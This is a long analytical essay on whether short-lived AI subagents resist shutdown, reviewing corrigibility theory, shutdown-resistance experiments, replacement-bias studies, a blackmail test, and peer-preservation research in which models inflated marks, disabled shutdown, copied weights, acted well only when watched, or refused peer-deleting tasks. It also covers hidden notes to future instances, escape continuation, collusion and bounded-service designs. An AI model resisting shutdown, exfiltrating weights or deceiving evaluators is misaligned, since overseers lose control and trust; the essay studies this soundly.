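*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a more hopeful argument about subagents. It describes an agent that is penalized for building unstoppable car factories. The penalty counts only fully assembled cars, so it gives the agent no incentive to put a stop function in a subagent that builds engines. The paper still predicts that agents will keep control of their subagents in most situations, because a subagent they can stop and redirect is more useful to them. This seems plausible, but it gives control to the agent that created the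 subagent. An orchestrator could keep the power to stop all twenty of its subagents and still have a reason to prevent the firm from stopping them.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The convergence argument moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026) objects to that step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent could similarly have several goals, some of which count against resisting shutdown.

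Suppose subagent seven also gives obeying the firm a weight of 0.2, on the same scale as the chance of finishing the module. It complies when a copy would take over, because resisting would raise that chance by only 0.05, but it still resists cancellation, which would lower the chance by 0.90. With a weight above 0.90, it would comply in both cases. Thorstad is right that we can't predict resistance from the usefulness of survival alone. His objection is also stronger for replaceable agents, since even a modest respect for instructions outweighs the little they would gain by resisting.

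However, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. To do that, an agent must put its goals ahead of nearly everything people care about. A subagent that reopens a cancelled task need only be slightly too committed to finishing its work, so Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe are less reassuring about smaller kinds of resistance.

Thorstad also criticizes a formal version of the convergence argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They prove, roughly, that most ways of assigning rewards to possible states favour keeping options open. In their model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it.

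Thorstad asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the agent can move around and count sheep but can never leave. The same mathematics implies that most agents would go to Dreamland, so the problem would be easy to fix. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

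Successors also complicate this model. Shutdown is a dead end for the instance, but if a fresh copy continues with the same goal, most of the options for achieving it remain open. Under the model, the instance would then have much less reason to avoid shutdown, though it would still have a reason to prevent the end of the whole project.

### What a request to stop tells the agent

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the important fact that people usually ask an agent to stop for a reason. Thorstad's dog would rather eat a disgusting thing it has found than not, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer in general to keep running, but prefer to stop when asked.

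A shutdown request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing might do harm. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to tampering with the shutdown button after the request, even if it wouldn't have minded before.

How much this helps depends on the agent's goal. If subagent seven's goal is to give the firm what the firm wants, it learns from the cancellation that the firm no longer wants the module. Finishing the module would then be worth nothing, and the 0.90 gain from resisting disappears. If its goal is the finished module itself, it learns only that someone is about to stop it from finishing, so it still has a reason to resist.

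Thornley doubts that developers could be confident of training a reliable aversion to tampering. They could train an agent not to block a shutdown button, but it might still mislead people, enlist other agents or create versions of itself that ignore the button. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from resisting if the gain were unusually large. Thorstad replies that imperfect obedience is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

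Neither argument is enough to predict how a particular model will behave. Thornley shows which preferences would lead a model to resist shutdown, and Thorstad shows how much more one would have to assume to predict a catastrophe. Learning which preferences current models act on requires experiments, and Thorstad thinks the existing experiments are too limited to support the strongest claims about shutdown.

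### What the remedy costs

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less useful. He compares a POST agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does the best it can for each possible run length and ignores how its actions affect that length.

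His example comes from work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. Suppose a game lasts two moves, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both available coins. An agent with no preference about length extends the game only about half the time. The designer can make this second agent's loss as large as they like by adding coins that it can reach only in the longer game.

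The comparison with taxes isn't quite fair, because the tax dodger would rather be free than in jail. A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake. But that doesn't help the user much, because the user wanted the extra coins.

Thornley's better reply is that POST agents can still plan ahead. With some additional conditions, they behave as if they had no influence over when they will shut down. A person who believed they had no influence over when they would die would still save money if they expected to live for a while. Similarly, an agent might give up $1 today to earn $3 tomorrow if it would probably still be running.

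Such a person might also take terrible risks, and Thornley accepts that POST agents can be reckless in the same way. In one of his examples, an agent steals $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, even though the theft will almost certainly get it shut down. People can then retrain it to care about the law, but only after it has stolen the money.

The loss Thorstad describes arises only when an agent could do more good by extending its run. A subagent with a fixed limit of forty minutes can't extend its run, so it loses nothing by having no preference about when it ends. An orchestrator may lose something, because it sometimes has good reasons to ask for another day.

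## Do short-lived instances in fact protect themselves, their peers or their successors?

Most experiments on shutdown resistance are shorter than subagent seven's forty minutes. Many last for one answer or a short series of tool calls, and the run ends soon afterwards whatever the model does. The experiments below show that a short life isn't enough to prevent resistance, but they don't show whether it makes resistance rarer, because none of them compares short runs with long ones.

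### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

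Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task only lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning, which shut it down.

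| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The warning arrives before the model has submitted its answers | 7% |
| The same, but the instructions say in advance that it must comply | 84% |
| The instructions also give shutdown priority over everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

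The last three versions also got full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The 7% looks worse than it is, because a model that first tried to save or submit its answers counted as not complying. With the advance notice, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress.

The final row is the most relevant to subagents, because all three models shut down readily once their task was done. The problems arose when they were interrupted before finishing, which can happen as easily in a forty-minute run as in a three-day one.

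Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. A commenter on their post disagreed, arguing that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts and that the clearer prompt merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that this was only a narrow kind of convergence, tied to one task, and that the results gave no evidence of a general tendency to stay in operation. Both sides agree about what the models did, and even the narrow kind is a nuisance for someone trying to stop a subagent halfway through a module.

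Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a firm that interrupts 10,000 subagents a day could see about 30 of them resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more runs, or a modified environment, might bring the resistance back.

Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm, and that the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came largely from Grok 4. Some of the resistance may not have been serious. In a third of the original runs where Gemini didn't comply, it expressed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed to comply less often after an advance notice, but it expressed the same doubt in 89% of those failures.

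### When a model judges its own replacement

A model can also protect itself by giving bad advice about whether to replace it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 scenarios, each of which gives benchmark scores for an AI system in use and a proposed replacement. The replacement always scores higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model judges each scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it favours its assigned system both times.

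Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. The rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. When they played the current system, models with high rates often cited switching costs and risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same concerns when they played the replacement.

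To check whether the models were simply arguing for whichever side they were on, Migliarini and colleagues had them judge the same scenarios as outsiders. The verdicts models gave as the replacement generally matched their verdicts as outsiders, but in the models with the highest rates, the verdicts given as the current system matched poorly. Most of the distortion therefore came from the side that stood to lose its place. This doesn't rule out role-play, since a model trained on a lot of writing about office politics has many examples of incumbents defending their jobs to imitate.

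A low rate isn't always a good sign. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and addressed the models by their own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with weaker scores, so its consistency may reflect a tendency to accept challengers regardless of their scores.

The relationship between the two systems also mattered. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B from 76.6% to 67.9%. For its reasoning version, the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, though that model's baseline varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, under its own name, accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. These results roughly fit Bostrom's suggestion that continuity of some kind matters more than the survival of a particular system.

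A test in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety, fits that idea less well. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer, and did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement didn't share them. Anthropic had told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and had left it no way to improve its chances of survival except blackmail. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

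In these tests, an instance gains little running time by resisting. A model judging its own replacement ends its run after giving the verdict, whether or not the verdict is biased. But the verdict affects whether the system stays in use, so an instance that runs for a few seconds can still favour the persistence of a much longer-lived system.

### Protecting a peer

*Peer-preservation* is behaviour by which one AI model protects another from being shut down or deleted. Yujin Potter and colleagues introduced the term in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which tested eight models in scenarios set at a fictional company. A model either marked another model's work, where a low mark would lead to shutdown, or managed files on a server that held the other model's weights. In both cases, doing the job properly would lead to the other model being shut down or deleted, and nobody asked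 the model being tested to prevent this.

All eight models sometimes protected themselves, their peers or their successors. They did so by inflating marks, disabling the shutdown, behaving honestly only when they thought people were watching, or copying the weights to another server. They protected even peers that had been uncooperative, but protected friendly ones more.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often objected openly. It refused tasks that would shut down the peer, calling them unethical, and argued that the peer should have an appeals process first. Open refusal still interferes with human control, but the person in charge knows about it.

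Models also protected themselves more often when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the peer would "lose its partner". Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar effect in a separate experiment on shutdown decisions. When the context mentioned a peer, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a system such as the billing project, every subagent has an orchestrator and nineteen fellow workers, so tests of models alone may underestimate how often subagents would protect themselves.

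The exact figures may not be reliable. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the statistically significant parts of the study on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of most trends, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

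The scenarios may also be unrealistic. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, that traced earlier findings of models scheming to save themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which businesses rarely use. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also tested whether models would copy weights in two harnesses that developers use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so frequently.

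But the scenarios contain another strong cue. The model learns about its history with the peer from a company file or a memory summary, which includes a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer and 2.1 for a bad one. Few companies would keep such a record, and an agent that finds one may reasonably infer that the record is supposed to matter.

This loyalty comes from a few lines about past cooperation. The instance has never worked with the peer, but minutes after reading those lines it treats the peer as a trusted partner. This resembles inherited goal drift, in which a new agent picked up a fault from the previous agent's history. Ending instances quickly doesn't remove this loyalty, but leaving the relationship out of the memory store might weaken it.

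"Shutdown" in these experiments also means that the peer is deleted or permanently withdrawn, whereas subagent seven's weights remain in use after it reports. The results therefore don't imply that an orchestrator would object each time a subagent finished, but they do suggest that it might overrate a subagent's work if it believed a poor report would get the underlying model withdrawn.

### Notes for later instances

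An instance that can't prolong its own run may still influence the next one. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The snapshot also fabricated legal documents and tried to write self-spreading software. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice, but it advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot even internally.

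Anthropic thinks most of this happened because the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and the snapshot took this literally. Anthropic addressed the fault before release. It did not have results from the same tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

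The notes are weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the snapshot was mostly pursuing goals that the testers had given it. They are better evidence that a short-lived instance can recognize that other instances will follow and try to enlist them.

The notes would matter only if later instances acted on them, and Anthropic's tests suggest that some would. In one scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 in its instructions that it had already copied itself out of the company's control without permission, and pointed it to a file of notes on its progress. The model generally read the notes and carried on with the escape. It started such an escape much more rarely, and mainly in extreme circumstances, such as when it found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for very harmful purposes.

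Anthropic attributes the difference to excessive deference to the user, who appeared to be an earlier instance of the model. It added specific training against the behaviour only very late, so the released model still largely had it. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and because models rarely start such attempts. The difference is still a concern for anyone relying on short runs, because if one instance in ten thousand starts something it shouldn't and leaves a clear record, the next instance may treat that record as its assignment.

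### What the model takes itself to be

Whether the end of a run counts as a loss may depend on what a model identifies with. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tests this by training each of five open-weight models to give a particular answer about what "I" refers to. The training examples contained only statements of identity, such as "You end when this process ends", and no preferences or goals. The trained models then made choices in written scenarios, with about 64 samples for each.

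One scenario proposed ending the running process and letting a new process with the same weights take over, similar to how a harness replaces one short-lived copy with another. Models trained to identify with the running instance rejected this 52 percentage points more often than models without that training. Training models to identify with their weights made them 45 points more likely to reject deleting those weights, but hardly affected their attitude to most other changes.

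The table gives average results from four other scenarios. In the first two, someone proposes to shut down the model's current deployment and delete its parameters, leaving the work to an identical deployment elsewhere or to an unrelated system. In the third, someone proposes making an extra copy that would bring no practical benefit. In the fourth, the model configures a more capable successor and can train it to be a continuation of itself instead of training it to follow the operator.

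| What the model identifies with | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves an extra copy of itself | Makes the successor its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% | 15% | 4% |
| Running instance | 11% | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% | 53% | 11% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% | 43% | 44% |
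| Preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% | 43% |

None of the trained identities is safe on every measure. A model that identifies with its running instance has little interest in successors but objects to being replaced, even by an exact copy. One that identifies with its goal lets a copy replace it almost every time, but it approves unnecessary copies about three times as often as an untrained model and often tries to continue itself in its successor. This is consistent with the argument about goals, that making an instance feel dispensable can increase its interest in whatever survives it.

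Although the untrained models were the least inclined to spread, that may not be a reason to leave a model's identity alone. The paper argues that if developers don't specify an identity, the model will form some idea of what it is from its ordinary training.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations and had no tools, and each version came from a single training run. A model that has learned to say "I am this process" may answer as a character with that belief would, and nobody has shown that it would act the same way during a real task.

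### Why do models behave like this?

For the maths tests, the simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish their task. This explains why clearer instructions had an effect and why the models always complied once they had given their answers. It doesn't explain peer-preservation, where protecting the peer meant doing the assigned job badly. The models weren't simply confused about their instructions either. In the replication, an AI classifier judged that in 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, the model had both recognized the conflict with its instructions and offered a justification in its reasoning.

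Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes Potter and colleagues as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or possibly solidarity among AIs. The replication's most useful addition was a test to distinguish these explanations, which kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low mark. Across four models, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This result counts strongly against AI solidarity and fits a general reluctance to harm, as do Claude Haiku's open objections.

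If that is right, part of the behaviour is a side effect of training that people otherwise approve of. It is reasonable for a model to learn to hesitate before getting a colleague fired, though falsifying the colleague's marks is still wrong. In that case, developers also can't remove the problem just by hiding that the peer is an AI.

The idea that models are imitating human writing is harder to test because it is compatible with almost any result. People defend their jobs, stand up for friends more than for rivals and prefer successors who resemble them, and models did versions of all three. The experiment on self-conception offers indirect support, because its training data included statements about when "I" would end but none that ending was bad. The models must have got that judgement from somewhere else, and human writing is an obvious source. Anthropic also noticed that early snapshots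 of Claude Opus 4 claimed some goals that seemed to come from published transcripts of AI safety research in its training data.

A stable drive to survive would persist through changes in wording and setting, but the self-preservation seen so far doesn't. With better instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate compliance rose from 7% to 100%, even when it faced a wipe. Explicitly telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its self-preservation rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and cut the rate for its reasoning version to 3.2%. The 32.1% is the best evidence here that instructions don't always prevent self-preservation, but it comes from the version that answers without reasoning first.

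Sensitivity to wording also makes the tests less reliable. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation reduced its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the ordinary version's rate hardly changed. A model that recognizes a test without being told could lower its score in the same way, so neither a low rate nor a high one can settle whether a model has a protective drive.

Developers can act on some of these explanations more easily than others. If a subagent resists because it wants to finish its module, one sentence in the handoff giving shutdown priority should remove most of the problem. A reluctance to harm colleagues is harder to remove with instructions, and after training it may appear in a different form. In the replication, the small model OLMo-3-7B misbehaved about as often at the end of its training as at an intermediate stage. Its rate of copying weights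 fell from 9.1% to 2.8% of runs, but its rate of behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

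## Would building AI from bounded, short tasks keep it safe?

In those experiments, testers put general-purpose models in situations where a run was about to end. Some researchers would rather prevent the problem by building the whole system from tasks so limited that no part has a reason to consider anything beyond its own task. Eric Drexler, Paul Christiano, and Michael Cohen with two colleagues have each developed a version of this idea, and their versions aim to keep the system safe in quite different ways.

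### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, such as translating a book, designing an engine part or training a better translator. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a single mind with plans of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that AI systems already worked roughly like this, doing something "that someone supposedly wants".

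His safety argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If that is right, a developer could apply superhuman intelligence to translating one sentence. The system would have no use for extra computers next week, because the sentence would be finished by then. Planning for next week would waste resources, so a developer who trains the system to translate well using few resources would tend to train such planning out of it.

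This claim is about training, so a forty-minute limit is not enough to satisfy it. Subagent seven had a bounded task, but it ran on a general model trained on many kinds of text and tasks, not one trained only to rewrite late-fee modules. Drexler's argument applies less well to such a model. In a 2025 essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he extends the argument to general models on the grounds that training selects them for doing tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for staying alive. The difference is real, but the peer-preservation results suggest that a model can learn protective behaviour without anyone selecting for it.

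Drexler also separates learning from use. A company can collect data from millions of miles of driving, train a new version of the software centrally, test it, and send it to every car in a fixed form. Because the software doesn't change as the cars drive, the tests remain informative after release.

He concedes that a whole economy of services would still show something like self-preservation, since useful software tends to stay in operation. He calls such tendencies tropisms and thinks it is a mistake to see a will behind them, as it would be with an ecosystem. But even without a will, a billing system may be very hard to switch off once a firm can no longer do without it.

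Drexler accepts that a badly chosen objective can still be dangerous. His example is a learning system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet against a company and then crash a power grid.

### Could the services collude?

Bounded services might also work together against the people using them. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent this, and he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column applies them to the billing project, assuming all twenty subagents run on the same model.

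| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The twenty subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | There are few | There are many | Twenty, which is a moderate number |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Depends on who checks the work |
| Similarity | They share a history and objectives | They differ, and some are adversaries | Same weights, same project |
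| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once, mostly unobserved | Each does one task, but all can read the shared repository |
| Common knowledge | They all know these circumstances | They mostly don't | Depends on the handoffs and project files |

Drexler would have several different systems propose answers and several others criticize them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. Each instance would have no memory of earlier problems and receive only the information its task required. Short lives help because an instance that decides once and forgets can't build a relationship with the others. But short lives don't make the instances less similar, and a shared memory store would undo much of the benefit.

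### Many short consultations

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was instead trying to work out how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. His answer relies on a very large number of short consultations. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organization that tested the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes.

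With one level of 100 helpers, that adds up to about 25 hours of thinking. If each helper can also call on 100 more, the total is about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. A third level brings it to about 250,000 hours, though nobody in the system has thought for more than 15 minutes.

Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name contains itself because the definition does: a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. Nobody could build this, but *iterated amplification* is a way to approximate it:

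1. Developers train a model to imitate what a person can do in a few minutes.
2. The person answers harder questions by dividing them among many copies of the model. This is the amplification.
3. Developers train a new model to give the answers that the whole group gave, which is called distillation.
4. The person gets copies of the new model as helpers, and the process repeats.

The time limit is short mainly so that training data is easier to collect. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), a report on an experiment in dividing up work, points out that it is easy to record many people thinking for ten minutes but impractical to record them thinking for ten years.

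Another commenter says the safety is supposed to come from honesty. Each unit puts all its effort into the question it was asked, and every message between units is in plain English that the operator can see. Researchers call a system *myopic* if it considers only its current question and ignores the long-term consequences of its answer. The commenter compares this to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an outsider could learn what was going on by reading the official paperwork. But real officials tell the boss what the boss wants to hear and talk to each other off the record, and training doesn't produce the honest kind of bureaucracy by default.

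Others in the discussion doubt that a faithful imitation of ten minutes of human thought would be safe to multiply by a million, because a person suddenly given enormous power might do terrible damage by accident. The commenter who emphasized honesty also suspects that no myopic system can be corrigible, although a system built from myopic parts might be. Its corrigibility would then have to come from how people put the parts together.

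### An agent that cares only about the current episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to prove that a short-sighted agent would be safe. Their agent tries to maximize only the reward it gets in the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, reads its output and gives the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode.

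Suppose the agent persuades the operator to go out and buy it more computers. By the time the operator has left the room, the episode is over and the agent can't gain any more of the reward it cares about, so it has no reason to seek power outside. It also can't lengthen the episode, which removes the motive that a subagent would have if it wanted to pass as many tests as possible in its own run. Unlike an agent under Thornley's proposal, which still cares how well a long run goes, this agent cares about nothing after the episode.

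The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could wrongly conclude that events outside the room affect the current reward, because its past experience might fit that theory too. Cohen and colleagues bias the agent against theories that take more memory to compute, and assume that a theory involving the outside world takes more. With this and some other assumptions, they prove that the agent will very probably eventually have no incentive to seek outside power, but the proof does not guarantee this for the early episodes.

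This agent isn't short-lived, because it remembers earlier episodes and improves from one to the next. Only its goals are short-term, whereas subagent seven ran briefly but may have had long-term goals. A sealed room is also impractical for rewriting a billing program. A subagent with tools and a key to the firm's repository can affect the outside world throughout its run, so the proof doesn't cover it.

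### Programming in ten-minute turns

If hard problems can't be divided into short tasks, developers will build something else, even if the short tasks are safe. Goldhaber and Evans ran their relay experiment from September to November 2018 to see how difficult it is for people to divide problems this way. They used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player worked for ten minutes on shared notes and code, then passed them to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

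The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one player working alone, who would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, because they made no rigorous comparison and many chains were very short. Only 25 of the 40 problems had more than five players.

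The longest chain shows one way the method can fail. Forty-one players made substantial progress on the same problem, but one faulty line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that.

One player describes opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

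Models read ten pages in seconds, so they wouldn't lose their turns to reading in quite the same way. But until someone divides the problem into steps that make sense on their own, a fresh instance is in much the same position as the forty-first player.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) also tested whether people can check work in pieces, which bears more directly on safety. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated one step at a time without seeing the others, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

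Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the results. Two other rules it tried gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

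Under a moderately strict rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations from a review called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which is consistent with the claim. Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but no short quotation could convey all the review's evidence against the claim. As Ought describes the pattern, such a claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full text as well.

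A short-lived checker in the billing project would face the same problem. It could read a module and its tests and approve the module, because the rule that the module breaks is in a file nobody showed the checker. A dishonest subagent could get past such a checker without stating anything false, just by choosing what to show it.

Ought expected larger trees of smaller steps to do better, but these results couldn't show whether adding the second layer of claims made any difference.

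### Copies that accept deletion for a shared aim

These schemes assume that the short-lived parts stay separate. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how they might act as one. The paper is about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work.

An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive, then start a copy from that saved state for each short job. The copy would end when the job was done, freeing the computer for another. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calls such copies *spurs* because they branch off from a main copy for a brief task. He suggests that they could also protect secrets, since a spur could read confidential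 material, report a short conclusion and end.

Most people would object to being deleted at the end of the working day. Emulations that accepted deletion for the sake of a common aim would have a large economic advantage over those that didn't. Shulman calls a group of such emulations a *superorganism*.

Short lives would help a group of AI copies stay united. Copies that are continually replaced from the same saved state have little time to develop the different experiences and goals that might divide copies living for years. Shulman imagines one lineage staffing an entire army, bureaucracy and police force in this way. Losing 90% of its members in a war would be no worse for the lineage than ordinary deletion and replacement, so it might start wars that no group of self-interested individuals would risk.

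In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to intelligent software in general. Language-model instances already fit part of the description, because they all start from the same weights and usually end without objecting. They may lack the shared aim. If they do have one and it conflicts with what people want, ending each instance quickly would preserve it, because the next instance would start with the same aim unchanged.

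Hanson responded in a post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he treated the paper as another argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. In his own book, copies of one person form an unusually close clan that still has internal conflicts. Which picture is more accurate depends on whether the copies care about their own survival, and it would be surprising if no emulations of people did.

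The same willingness to be deleted could help people keep control. Shulman describes two countries that sign a treaty but don't trust each other's inspectors. The countries could send joint teams of AI copies, allow them to send only short public messages that leave no room for codes, and regularly return them to a saved state so that they can't keep military secrets. Resetting the copies protects both countries only because the messages they can send are also restricted.

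### Copies that fail together

Copies can cause harm even without cooperating. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2020 essay on "homogeneity" that most advanced AI systems in use would probably be copies or close relatives of one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so companies have a strong incentive to train a few models and run many copies of each. If one copy has a dangerous goal, the others probably have it too, and there may be no trustworthy copies to warn people.

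The same applies to ordinary mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 10% of faulty modules. If three checkers make mistakes independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% of faulty modules will get past all three, and adding more copies can't bring that below 5%. The problem gets worse if the same model wrote the modules, because it may miss the same faults when checking that it missed when writing.

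Because the copies are the same, people can learn about all of them by testing some, and can correct them all by correcting the weights. But Drexler's defence against collusion depends on diverse systems, which cost more than running one model everywhere.

### Would competition favour lasting agents?

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people wouldn't stick with systems that only give advice, because a system that acts on its own saves the time a person would spend approving each step. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think about something.

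Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in his 2019 comments on Drexler's report. Someone has to decide where one service ends and the next begins, and a more unified agent may do better on open-ended work because it doesn't have to fit its thinking into those divisions. The relay experiment gives this some support.

Drexler accepts part of the first objection. He writes that quick reactions in markets and on battlefields can be valuable enough for people to hand over tactical control despite the risks. He thinks strategic decisions are different because more is at stake, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get. On learning, he argues that a central developer who pools the experience of a million systems will learn more than any one of them could. He also expects people to want some agents that plan and act, but he claims that nobody needs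 a single, self-improving agent to get the benefits of advanced AI.
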